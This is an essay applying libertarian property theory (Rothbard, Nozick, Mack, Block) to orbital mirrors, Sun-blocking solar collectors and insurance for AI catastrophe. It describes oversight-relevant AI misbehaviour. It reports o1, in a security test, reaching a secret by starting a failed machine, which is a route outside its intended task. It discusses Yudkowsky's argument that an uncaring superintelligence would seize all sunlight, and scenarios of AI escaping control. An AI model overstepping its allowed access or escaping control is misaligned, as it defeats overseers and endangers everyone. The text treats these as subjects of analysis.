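A mirror in orbit could instead light up a town after dark. In 1993 a Russian spacecraft unfolded a reflector 20 metres wide, which swept a faint patch of light across Europe. Because the Sun is a disc and not a point, a flat mirror 600 kilometres up lights a patch at least 5.5 kilometres wide. A mirror of 1,000 square metres at that height could light the patch more than ten times as brightly as a full moon does.

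The mirror sends light onto other people's property, so Rothbard's rule on excessive light covers it. A woman who can't sleep because of the mirror has much the same claim as a neighbour kept awake by gas turbines, if her house was there before the mirror. The mirror's customers can consent to the light for themselves but not for her.

A farmer whose crops die in the shade of collectors has no claim under the rule against invasion, because the collectors send nothing onto his land. Unless people already have a right to sunlight, a company may therefore starve a town by blocking its sunlight, even though the rule forbids keeping the town awake by shining light on it at night. Several libertarians have proposed limits on taking or using unowned things that might prevent this. They did not discuss solar collectors, so the conclusions below are inferred from their rules.

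### Nozick's desert water hole

John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher from whom libertarians take the idea of homesteading, held that people could take unowned things if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick points out that a strict reading of this condition would rule out permanent property altogether. Suppose no land is left for someone to claim. Whoever took the last plot wronged him by leaving him none, so that claim was not rightful. But then whoever took the second-to-last plot left none that could rightfully be claimed, so that claim was not rightful either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, including the first.

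Nozick avoids this by distinguishing between losing the chance to acquire something and losing the free use of something one was already using. His version of the Lockean proviso counts only the second loss. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, argues that the Lockean proviso still implies that nobody owns any natural resource, because taking any resource leaves others worse off in a way the proviso forbids. If so, a company could not own the sunlight it collected, and a farmer could not own her field either.

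Nozick argues that a man may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same limit applies if he owns one of many water holes and the others dry up through no fault of his, though it might not apply if his survived because he had taken special precautions. Nor may the owner of the only island in the area order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. Nozick thinks the owners' rights never extended that far, because the proviso continues to limit a thing's use after someone has acquired it. He does not think an emergency overrides their rights in these cases.

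A company that took all the Earth's sunlight would be like the man with the water hole. People had sunlight before the company arrived, so it may not take the light and sell it back to them. Nozick allows a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals to set his own terms, since he has not deprived sick people of anything they had before. The company could make the same argument about its collectors and the computing they power, but not about the sunlight.

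A 1% dimming is harder to judge. Nozick allows someone to take something even when this would make others worse off, as long as the taker compensates them. People in hot countries might welcome a cooler planet, but a farmer at the northern edge of the wheat belt could lose her crop, and the company would have to compensate her.

The company might not owe the farmer even that. Nozick measures whether people are worse off against a very low baseline, roughly life without private property, and expects only a catastrophe or something like a desert island to violate the proviso. The farmer is surely better off than that baseline. Vallentyne reads the proviso more strictly and asks whether she is worse off than if this particular resource had stayed unowned. His reading suits sunlight better, because under Nozick's a company could keep taking more of it as long as people remained better off than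 they would be without private property.

The proviso covers many small contributors more easily than Rothbard's rules do. It limits owners who make others worse off "in coordination with others or independently of them". If 1,000 companies each took 0.1% of the Earth's light, none could avoid the limit by showing that its own share was harmless. Nozick does not say which companies would have to remove their collectors. He thought a free market would never violate the proviso in practice.

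### Mack's rule against disabling people

Kinsella (2025) says that he and Hoppe reject the Lockean proviso, so the Earth's main protection in Kinsella's theory is an easement. Eric Mack, who defends "elbow room" for minor pollution, derives a different limit from self-ownership itself in *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (1995). Rodgers (2021) explains this limit with a story in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*. Whenever Zelda is about to use an object, Adam uses a magic wand to make it fly out of her reach. He never touches her or anything she owns, but Mack thinks he violates her rights, because owning her powers means little if he can prevent her from using them on anything.

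Mack's proviso limits what people may do with property that is rightfully theirs. Unlike Nozick's, it applies whether or not anyone has taken an unowned thing. A company would keep its collectors but could not use them to make other people's abilities useless. Taking all the sunlight would make every farmer's ability to farm useless, just as using Adam's wand to pull the seeds out of the ground would.

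Mack also forbids some acts that take away only part of people's powers. Adam wrongs Zelda if his wand lets her use objects only when she is blindfolded. But people may reduce one another's opportunities to some extent. If Harry makes plastic from a natural material and leaves plenty for Sally, she has no complaint. Dimming the Earth by 1% would affect most people the way Harry's use of the material affects Sally. For the wheat farmer, Mack would ask whether the market still offered suitable work to someone with her abilities.

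Rodgers doubts that anyone can apply this rule without asking what nature would have provided. He imagines a woman who gathers all she needs in a few moments a day, until Adam uses his wand to make the food roll away and she has to work 60 hours a week. Another woman works just as long because her food runs away by itself, while Adam watches. Both women face the same hardship, but only the first has a complaint against Adam.

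Rodgers proposes to compare a person's surroundings with what they would now be like if humans had never existed. By that standard, the baseline for sunlight is full, unblocked sunlight. The baseline for temperature is cooler than today's because people have warmed the planet. Collectors that cancelled some of the warming would therefore bring the climate closer to the baseline, though they would also make the days slightly darker. Rodgers declines to say how much of nature's help an owner must leave to others, and thinks any exact figure, such as 93%, would be arbitrary.

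His comparison also distinguishes harming people from refusing to help them. If a meteor caused an ice age, Adam could stay in a bunker he had stocked and owe nothing to a woman freezing outside. A company with fusion reactors would likewise owe the Earth no heat if the Sun faded naturally, but it would have wronged everyone if its own collectors had caused the cold.

### Block's rule against enclosing land

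Block (2016), in *Forestalling, Positive Obligations and the Lockean and Blockian Provisos*, rejects Locke's condition that people leave land as good as what they take, because it would stop them from turning unowned land into property. Under this condition, they could claim only the best tenth of the Earth, or with finer divisions the best hundredth, and eventually not even a square inch.

Block accepts a limit on homesteading. If a man homesteads a ring of land and lets nobody cross it, he keeps everyone else from claiming the land in the middle, which he has not homesteaded. Block thinks the man must let them through. Block would also forbid homesteading a strip half a mile wide and 10,000 miles long, because it would cut people off from whatever lay on the other side.

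Kinsella objects that this would give people an easement over any land they need to cross to reach something they want. He imagines an island on which B's land separates A's from C's. While C is alive, A may cross only if B agrees, but if C dies and his land becomes unowned, Block's rule lets A cross without B's agreement. Block admits that this "sounds awkward" but accepts it because he thinks no land should stay unowned when someone wants it. Dominiak, in *The Blockian Proviso and the Rationality of Property Rights*, defends Block's rule as part of homesteading, not an addition to it.

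Block's rule does little for the Earth, even though a shell of collectors around the Sun looks like a perfect example of enclosure. The rule protects people who want to enter an enclosed area and claim something there, but people on Earth want the sunlight to reach them. If the company that owned the shell used half the light and wasted the rest inside, rivals could demand a way in to collect the unused half. If it used all the light, they would have nothing left to claim. The rule therefore treats a company that takes all the light more favourably than one that takes half and blocks the rest.

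Collectors that took 1% of the Earth's light would leave wide gaps and enclose nothing. In Block's theory, the Earth's best protection is therefore people's right to the overhead light they have already homesteaded.

### Equal shares of the Sun

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If left-libertarians divided that equally among a little over eight billion people, each would get about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a quarter of what the Earth receives, so four people's shares would be enough to light the planet.

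The figure shows how small the Earth's claim is, but it also means that a company with four owners could take all the light that reaches the Earth, say that this was less than their fair share, and invite everyone else to collect light elsewhere in the solar system. Left-libertarians have two answers, which correspond to two versions of the view that Vallentyne describes. In one version, shares must be equal in value, and light that falls on farms and cities is worth far more than the same amount travelling into empty space. In the other, each person must leave others an equally good opportunity for wellbeing, and the owners would not do that if they took all the Earth's light.

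A person may keep more than an equal share if he pays the others what the excess would fetch in a competitive market. A company could therefore dim the Earth by 1% if it paid rent. The simple version would divide the rent equally among everyone, so the wheat farmer who lost her crop would receive no more than a city-dweller who hardly noticed. Nozick would direct the compensation to the farmer. The equal-opportunity version could also give her more if the dimming had left her with poorer prospects.

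If AI systems could own themselves, left-libertarians might have to give them shares too, and each human's share would shrink. But all living people together would still be entitled to at least as much light as the Earth receives until there were about 18 billion billion claimants.

| Limit | Dimming of 1% | Dimming of 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule against invasion | Lawful | Lawful |
| Easement by long use | Forbidden without the holders' consent | Forbidden without the holders' consent |
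| Proviso against making others worse off | Lawful if the company compensates the losers, and perhaps without payment | Forbidden |
| Proviso against disabling others | Probably lawful, except towards people who lose their livelihood and can find no other | Forbidden |
| Rule against enclosing unowned land | Lawful | Lawful if the collectors use all the light |
| Equal shares | Lawful in return for rent | Forbidden, unless the company could pay what the light is worth to everyone alive |

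### Whether an AI would leave the Earth its light

A right protects people only against those who respect it or can be forced to. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that does not care about them. He rejects the view, held by some people, that such an AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He argues that being able to spare something is not a reason to give it away. If the AI built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, leaving a hole for the Earth's light would reduce the энергy it collects by 4.5 ten-billionths. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune he attributes to the businessman Bernard Arnault is about $77, and Arnault does not give away $77 just because he can afford to.

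The hole could cost much more than that, because the Sun is far wider than the Earth. In a shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the hole would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide for everyone on the day side to receive full sunlight. About 14 millionths of the Sun's light would escape through it, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $2.3 million. Collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed the Earth and bring the cost back down.

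Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy the light. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the labour one country needs for its hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45. But this does not show that the weaker party can earn enough to live on. Cars replaced horses because a horse's work was no longer worth the price of its hay. An AI might likewise get more from the Earth's sunlight than people could offer for it.

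He expects at least some AIs to want all the light because companies train their models to keep working on hard problems and would replace a model that was content with very little. He points to a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The computer that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 started it and had it print the secret that o1 was looking for. Even an AI with modest aims might build one with larger aims.

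The argument does not rule out an AI that spares the Earth because it cares about people. Yudkowsky notes that such an AI could keep eight billion human bodies running on 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each, or about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Caring about people would therefore be enough even in a small solar system, and an AI that did not care would have no reason to leave them any light, however large the solar system was.

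Critics answer that powerful parties usually trade with weaker ones because they would lose more by fighting. Billionaires pay their workers much more than $77, and some countries with almost no army keep their land. AIs will also start out in a world with courts and contracts. If many AIs rely on those institutions to deal with one another, they have reason not to seize people's property, since any of them might have its own property seized next.

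This reply works best while people are still productive and AIs have something to fear from a breakdown of the law. It works less well if AIs can agree to respect one another's property but not people's. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans who reached a new continent and found it more profitable to take the land than to trade with the people living on it.

### What owning sunlight would change

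The argument about trade assumes that people own what the AI wants. A billionaire pays his workers because their labour is theirs to sell. If nobody on Earth has a right to sunlight, an AI could block it with its collectors while keeping every contract and never touching anyone's property. It would not need to fight people or trade with them. If people did own the sunlight, the $77 would be a debt rather than a gift, which matters if the AI obeys the law but isn't generous.

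Whether people own an easement to sunlight would also determine who may use force. If they do, they may destroy the collectors in self-defence. If they do not, and no proviso limits the company, destroying the collectors would be aggression, and the company could lawfully defend them even if they darkened the Earth.

A right to the Earth's sunlight would restrict other people very little, unlike the general right to slanting light that Block rejects. It would limit only what anyone may build between the Earth and the Sun, and even the large hole in a shell at Mercury's distance leaves more than 99.99% of the Sun's light for others. A libertarian could accept this right and still reject the Eden Roc's claim, but he would need to add a principle that Rothbard does not supply, about how much a right may burden others.

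The kind of right people hold to sunlight also matters. If each person held a separate easement, the company would have to buy from everyone, because collectors millions of kilometres away could not shade only the farms whose owners agreed to sell their light. One person's refusal could then block even a degree of cooling that most people wanted. A proviso gives nobody such a veto, because the company can go ahead if it leaves no one worse off.

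Joint ownership of the Earth's sunlight would avoid separate vetoes, but people would have to acquire it first. C4SS's essay suggests how they could, because it sets no limit on how large a group can receive a gift. Whoever first homesteaded the sunlight could give it to the whole human race. The eight billion joint owners would then need a way to decide how much to sell, and a body that decided for all of them would look much like a government.

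## A proposal to make AI companies pay for risk in advance

A right to sunlight, or to damages for heat, cannot help people after they are dead. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that anyone whose work might kill everybody should pay people in advance for the risk. He called this "apocalypse insurance" and argued that even an uncompromising libertarian should accept it. Under Rothbard's theory, however, nobody may collect the payment by force, and Nozick's theory does not specify how large a risk must be before payment is required.

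### Soares's argument

Soares starts from the common libertarian view that a factory owner must pay for the lead dust he puts into his neighbours' air. He argues that a company is in effect stealing if it can do more damage than it could ever pay for, because it keeps the profit if things go well and leaves other people with the loss if they don't.

Liability insurance normally solves the problem. Suppose each of 100 factory owners has a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times everything he owns. On average one of them will cause it, and they can cover the loss if each puts a tenth of his wealth into a common fund.

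Insurance doesn't work if the accident would kill everyone. An insurer would sell a policy against it for almost nothing, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore wants companies to pay each person at risk in advance for bearing the risk. One reader objected that this is not insurance and is closer to a sale. Soares compares the risk to that of aeroplanes, which have a tiny chance of crashing into the houses they fly over. A strict libertarian might charge the airline a small sum for that chance, which would give it a reason to buy safer planes.

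In Soares's ideal, people would enforce the payment without violence, by refusing to trade with a company that had not paid, just as they would with a known thief. Rothbard could accept such a boycott, because he holds that everyone is free to shun whomever they like.

Shipping shows how powerful a refusal to deal can be. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a tanker needs insurance against spills and collisions to dock at nearly all major oil terminals, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply when ships carrying its oil could not get cover. But while a tanker has to dock somewhere, a company whose robots mined its materials and built its factories might not need to trade with anyone. Soares himself doubts that the world could organise a boycott, and as a last resort he supports a worldwide halt to AI development enforced by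 governments.

### Rothbard's burden of risk

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard allows people to use force in self-defence only once someone has begun an "overt act" against them. Pointing a gun at someone counts, even before it is fired, but insults, owning a weapon and vague threats about the future do not. Rothbard quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who requires the act to be more than "risky" and says the person must intend a crime and have gone some way towards committing it.

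A reader cited Rothbard's rule against Soares because Soares had claimed that libertarians could accept his proposal without giving up any principle. The reader thought the danger from AI looked like the kind of "vague and future" threat that Rothbard, in *The Ethics of Liberty*, said would excuse all manner of tyranny. The reader added that Walter Block thinks flying planes over houses and running nuclear power plants violate nobody's rights, despite the risk. But the reader blamed the theory and not Soares, reasoning that a theory of rights ought to condemn a serious risk of killing everyone.

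Rothbard anticipates the objection that waiting for an overt act is dangerous. He replies that the law can only move risk from one person to another, not reduce it overall. Having to wait leaves people more exposed to attack, but it also makes them safer from frightened strangers who might shoot them in supposed self-defence. He also considers risk subjective, so he thinks nobody can measure it or add it up across people. In his view, each person should carry the "proper burden of risk" that comes with his own body and property. People may share their risks through voluntary insurance, but no group may force others to take on its risks.

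Rothbard's first claim, that the law only moves risks around, is hard to believe, because good brakes on a lorry make both the driver and the pedestrians safer. And if nobody can compare risks, he cannot know that the claim is true. His last point helps Soares, who could say that an AI company is a group forcing its risks on eight billion others. Rothbard would answer that the company has forced nothing on anyone until it invades somebody, but that assumes a grave risk is not already an invasion, which is the point in dispute.

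Rothbard's rule usually leaves victims free to sue after the harm. But if an act kills everyone, there is nobody left to sue and no court to hear the case, so the rule neither forbids the act beforehand nor allows anyone to punish it afterwards.

Another reader tried to extend the right of self-defence to such cases. Suppose a neighbour stacks dynamite against the edge of your land and runs a fuse to it, insisting that he just likes how it looks. Surely you needn't wait until he lights the fuse. Now suppose he builds a homemade nuclear reactor instead. He means no harm but greatly overestimates his skill. The reader would let you stop him if a reasonable person would be highly confident that the reactor threatened serious harm.

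The reactor fails Barnett's test because the neighbour intends no crime. Rothbard also rejects the reasonable-person standard as vague. A third reader worried, more practically, that officials who can charge people for harm they have not yet done could use this power against any activity they disliked.

### A planet too hot or too dark to live on

Soares was writing about AI that escapes human control, but his argument also applies to an industrial build-out that might make the planet uninhabitable. He did not discuss such a build-out, so the conclusions about it below are inferences.

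Suppose a company builds robot factories to supply its data centres, and the number of factories doubles every year. Their waste heat harms nobody yet. Under Rothbard's rule, nobody may stop the company from laying the first foundations, since it means no harm and any damage is years away. The case for stopping it from building solar collectors is even weaker. Unless people already have a right to sunlight, the finished collectors wouldn't count as an invasion, so building them can't be an attempt at one.

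If the company published a plan to build enough reactors to overheat the planet in ten years, the threat would no longer be vague, but it still wouldn't be imminent. By the time it became imminent, people might have only a few years to act, because the heat would be doubling every year.

Unlike sudden extinction, overheating would injure some people long before it killed everyone, so the survivors could sue, and the planet would cool again after the machines stopped. The payment in advance that Soares proposes is essential only if nobody could stop the machines, either because the company had become stronger than the courts or because the machines no longer obeyed the company. The company should therefore pay for the chance that the build-out becomes impossible to stop. Engineers can reduce that chance, for example by making the robots depend on a part that only outsiders produce.

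A build-out could also ruin people without invading their person or property. One reader of Soares's proposal imagined AIs that gradually become better than people at every job and outbid them for land, food and energy. Under Rothbard's theory, these people have no more claim than the razor-blade seller who loses his customers, and if they band together to demand payment, they are the aggressors. Soares's charge of theft does not apply, because the AIs have paid for everything they took. Another reader suggested giving every living person a share of the universe now, to keep or sell. The first reader replied that clever AIs would soon talk people out of their shares.

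### Nozick's three options

Nozick thinks that risk poses a serious problem for any theory of natural rights. If killing a man violates his rights, how small a chance of killing him also violates them? One answer is to forbid any act whose expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, exceeds a fixed limit. But if stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, the limit could hardly be higher than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is already an expected harm of a penny, and a driver who overtakes a cyclist may well impose a larger risk.

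Nozick finds it hard to imagine any principled place to draw the line, and says that nobody has produced a satisfactory theory that avoids drawing one. He lists three ways of treating a risky act:

1. forbid it, and punish whoever does it even if nobody is hurt;
2. permit it if the person who does it compensates those he actually harms; or
3. permit it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not they are harmed.

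Soares's proposal is the third option. Nozick thinks this is the fairest way to permit such acts, but fears that calculating each risk and paying everyone would be enormously expensive. Paying only those who are harmed costs much less to administer.

For ordinary risks, people can convert payment to everyone exposed into payment to victims, and the reverse. If everyone exposed receives money, they can pool it and give it to whoever gets hurt. If only victims receive money, a person can sell in advance the right to whatever his estate would collect for his death. Neither conversion works for extinction, because nobody would survive to draw on the pool or collect the compensation. A promise to compensate victims would then amount to permission to take the risk for free. That leaves only a ban or payment to everyone exposed, though Nozick does not draw this conclusion himself.

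Nozick discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people let one another impose "normal" risks of death without payment, because each gains the freedom to do the same. Nozick objects that a child who dies from such a risk never gets to use that freedom. The proposal fits AI companies even less well, because most people will never impose a comparable risk on the companies in return.

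Rabinowitz points out that when the fairest payments are too expensive to arrange, Nozick's theory leaves people who bear more risk than they create with no remedy, because nobody may force the others into a fairer scheme. He adds that the people who benefit from the unequal risk have no reason to agree to a change.

### The epileptic driver and the dangerous factory

Some people could not pay for the harm they might do. If the law forbade all their risky acts, they would have very little freedom, since almost everything carries some risk, but if it permitted them all, other people could be harmed without full compensation.

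Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid an act that only might harm them must compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. His example is a man with epilepsy who wants to drive. The man might drive all his life without hitting anyone, and in a society built around cars, a ban would force him to pay for taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick would let other people forbid him to drive, but they would have to make up for that disadvantage.

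Not everyone who is stopped from taking a risk is owed compensation under the principle. If a factory owner wants to use a very dangerous but efficient process that will hurt nobody if all goes well, Nozick thinks the neighbours may stop him and owe him nothing for his lost profits. He also thinks people owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them.

Nozick asks whether the ban leaves a person at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. It is not enough that nearly everyone drives while few people run dangerous factories, because the factory owner can say that he is only earning a living, as everyone else does. An owner who has other profitable uses for his factory is not at a disadvantage. If the dangerous process were his only way to make a living, the neighbours might owe him compensation.

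An AI company is in much the same position as the factory owner. If people stopped it from starting a build-out that might overheat the planet, they would owe it no compensation, however large the profits it had hoped for, because it could still put its money and engineers to other uses. A ban on all data centres would be different, because it would take away services that nearly everyone uses.

The company could not get rich by threatening people either. Nozick describes a neighbour who plans an ugly building solely to sell his promise not to put it up. Buying that promise leaves people no better off than if he had left them alone, so he may charge only for what he gives up, which is nothing. Likewise, a company that planned to darken the sky only so that governments would pay it not to could charge them nothing.

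None of this shows how dangerous a factory must be before the neighbours may close it. Nozick notes that a society might allow trains because they are useful but forbid playing Russian roulette on passers-by, even if the gun has enough empty chambers to make the two equally dangerous. He admits that, without a government, nobody would be entitled to make that decision for everyone.

### The price of a risk to everyone

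The cost of Soares's proposal depends on the probability of disaster and on how much people would want to be paid for bearing the risk. Suppose the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would accept payment at a rate of $10 million per life, close to the figure that American government agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

| Chance of killing everyone | Payment per person | Total |
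| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $82 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8.2 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $82 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $8,200 trillion |

The largest technology companies could perhaps afford the first sum. A one-in-a-thousand risk would cost about two-thirds of the world's yearly output, so charging for it amounts to forbidding it. Soares accepts this. He thinks the risk from AI is very large and wants the developers to stop.

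For smaller risks, the price would give companies a financial reason to improve safety. A company that reduced the chance of an unstoppable build-out from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would save about $8.1 trillion, enough to pay for a very good off switch.

People disagree about the probability by far more than any insurer could tolerate. One reader used forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI destroys the world before 2100, valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, and spread the cost over 77 years, which came to about $100 billion a year. Including the value of people's lives, at $10 million each, would raise the charge to about $4 trillion a year. Someone who puts the chance of everyone's death at 10% would charge about 26 times as much.

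Soares suggests using prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to settle the probability. But nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. The optimist can instead pay the pessimist up front, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if they both survive, though such bets tie up money for decades. Rothbard would take disagreement about the probability as evidence that nobody can measure the risk.

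Courts would not help either if they required a high probability of harm. The judges in Lliuya's suit found a flood risk of about 1% too small, but a 1% chance of killing everyone would cost $820 trillion at the rate in the table.

The calculation also assumes that someone who accepts $10 for a one-in-a-million risk would accept $1 million for a risk of one in ten. Many people would refuse. One reader said he would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but that no sum would be enough if he already had $50 million.

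### One refusal, and payment from future gains

Soares presents the payment as a trade that leaves both sides better off. A trade needs consent, and out of 8.2 billion people somebody will say no. Others will hold out for a share of the profits, and small children can't consent. If everyone has to consent, the company can't take even a one-in-a-million risk, and the airline can't fly over anyone's house.

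A court could instead set a price and make the company pay it to everyone, including those who object. That would make the scheme workable, but the company would be risking people's lives without their permission, so Soares could no longer call it a trade. He says he is only making the point that a risk nobody has paid for is a kind of theft, not offering a finished policy.

Nozick's rules for certain harm might excuse the lack of consent, because asking eight billion people would be extremely expensive. But he allows someone who compensates people to cross their boundaries without consent only if this causes no general fear, and many people would fear for their lives if they knew about the risk. In a footnote, Nozick asks whether someone who frightens people could hand out tranquillisers instead of compensating them, and leaves the question open. If tranquillisers aren't an acceptable substitute,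 these rules imply that the law should forbid imposing a serious risk on everyone rather than charge for it.

Soares would also let a company pay partly out of the wealth that its technology might create. One reader objected that a company could then pay without spending anything today or becoming any less dangerous. If OpenAI planned to keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the other 90%, it could promise to keep only 9%, and the extra 1% would be worth far more than any premium. The company would never have to keep that promise if its AI killed everyone.

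Soares partly foresaw this problem. If a safer company would have produced the same benefits two years later, then the first company adds only two years of benefits, and perhaps it may pledge no more than that. He also doubts that the future is a company's to give away. That doubt is stronger for solar collectors, because a company that compensated people for the risk of darkness with power from its collectors might be giving them sunlight they already had a right to.

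### Warren's critique of Nozick

Nozick discussed risk in order to justify the state. He imagined that a dominant protection firm would forbid outsiders to use risky methods of justice against its clients, and would compensate the outsiders by protecting them too. Warren argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) that neither the ban nor the compensation is legitimate.

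The firm may forbid a method just because too little is known about it. Warren thinks this would justify almost any use of force, and he quotes Rothbard's warning that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". He would instead allow force against aggressive actions, and he refuses to define aggression by any level of probability. For example, an armed robber entering a house is already acting aggressively, but known robbers who meet for pizza have attacked nobody, even though their meeting may make a robbery more likely.

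Warren also objects that a fair price cannot exist without a free exchange. Nozick has to say that the firm has compensated a man justly even if he understands the offer and turns it down. The objection applies equally to Soares's payment if a court sets the price.

This approach easily handles a villain like Warren's Professor Evil, who builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Warren thinks it would be right to kill a mad scientist to save the world, but he concedes in a footnote that his idea of aggressive action does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. AI companies do not want to kill anyone, so a build-out that might get out of control is much closer to a dangerous experiment than to the professor's machine. Warren gives good reasons to distrust Nozick's answer, but he has no answer of his own for the case that worries Soares.

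### Insurance for disasters that leave survivors

Most of the recent proposals for AI insurance concern disasters that would leave someone able to collect compensation. They would make Nozick's second option, payment to those actually harmed, more reliable, because the money would exist before the accident.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance makes accidents less likely. It can make them more likely, since an insured company has less to lose. But an insurer can inspect its clients, charge the reckless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, expects these controls to work best for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because those people can't punish a bad product as customers can. He recommends requiring the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes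 only, ideally through a specialised insurer they own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a fund, and the AI developer pays them interest every year. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. The trigger could be a court judgment, a measurable event or a total of losses across the industry. A safety index would set part of each developer's interest rate, so safer developers would pay less.

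Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund in an average year and would demand 10% to 14% interest because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. The larger sum would compensate for 50 deaths at $10 million per life, and is about 0.6% of the $82 billion that a one-in-a-million risk to everyone would cost. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, still a small fraction of the $82 billion.

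Such bonds might suit the early stages of overheating. Waste heat is easy to estimate from energy use, so a bond could pay farmers when total waste heat reached an agreed level, without anyone having to prove whose heat had damaged which crop. The bonds would help against a build-out that killed everyone only to the extent that the safety index made it less likely.

These risks are hard to price because there is no record of past losses. AI Frontiers reports that sceptics point to cyber insurance, which is still immature after two decades. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers would nevertheless judge the risk more honestly than auditors chosen by the developers, because insurers would have their own capital at stake.

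Rothbard would object to any law requiring this insurance, as he does to pollution permits. Nozick's treatment of the dangerous factory could justify such a law if the danger were great enough. Neither would object if a power company or a landlord refused to deal with an uninsured developer.

Two other proposals would change who pays after a disaster. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers strictly liable, as the law already does for blasting and toxic chemicals. Rothbard would agree, though he would still make the victim prove who caused the harm. A scheme described in Lawfare would make the other developers cover any damage that one developer couldn't pay for, each in proportion to the risk it posed. Rothbard would call this forcing innocent people to pay for someone else's wrong.

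Some legislation limits what developers could owe. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) discusses California's 2025 safety law, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would restrict lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify for this protection, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

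Libertarians who disagree about Soares's proposal could all oppose that bill. Under strict liability, even careful companies are liable for the harm they cause, and publishing a report doesn't give them a right to injure people. The bill would also weaken Rothbard's reason for making people wait until a company has harmed them, because some of those who waited could no longer sue.
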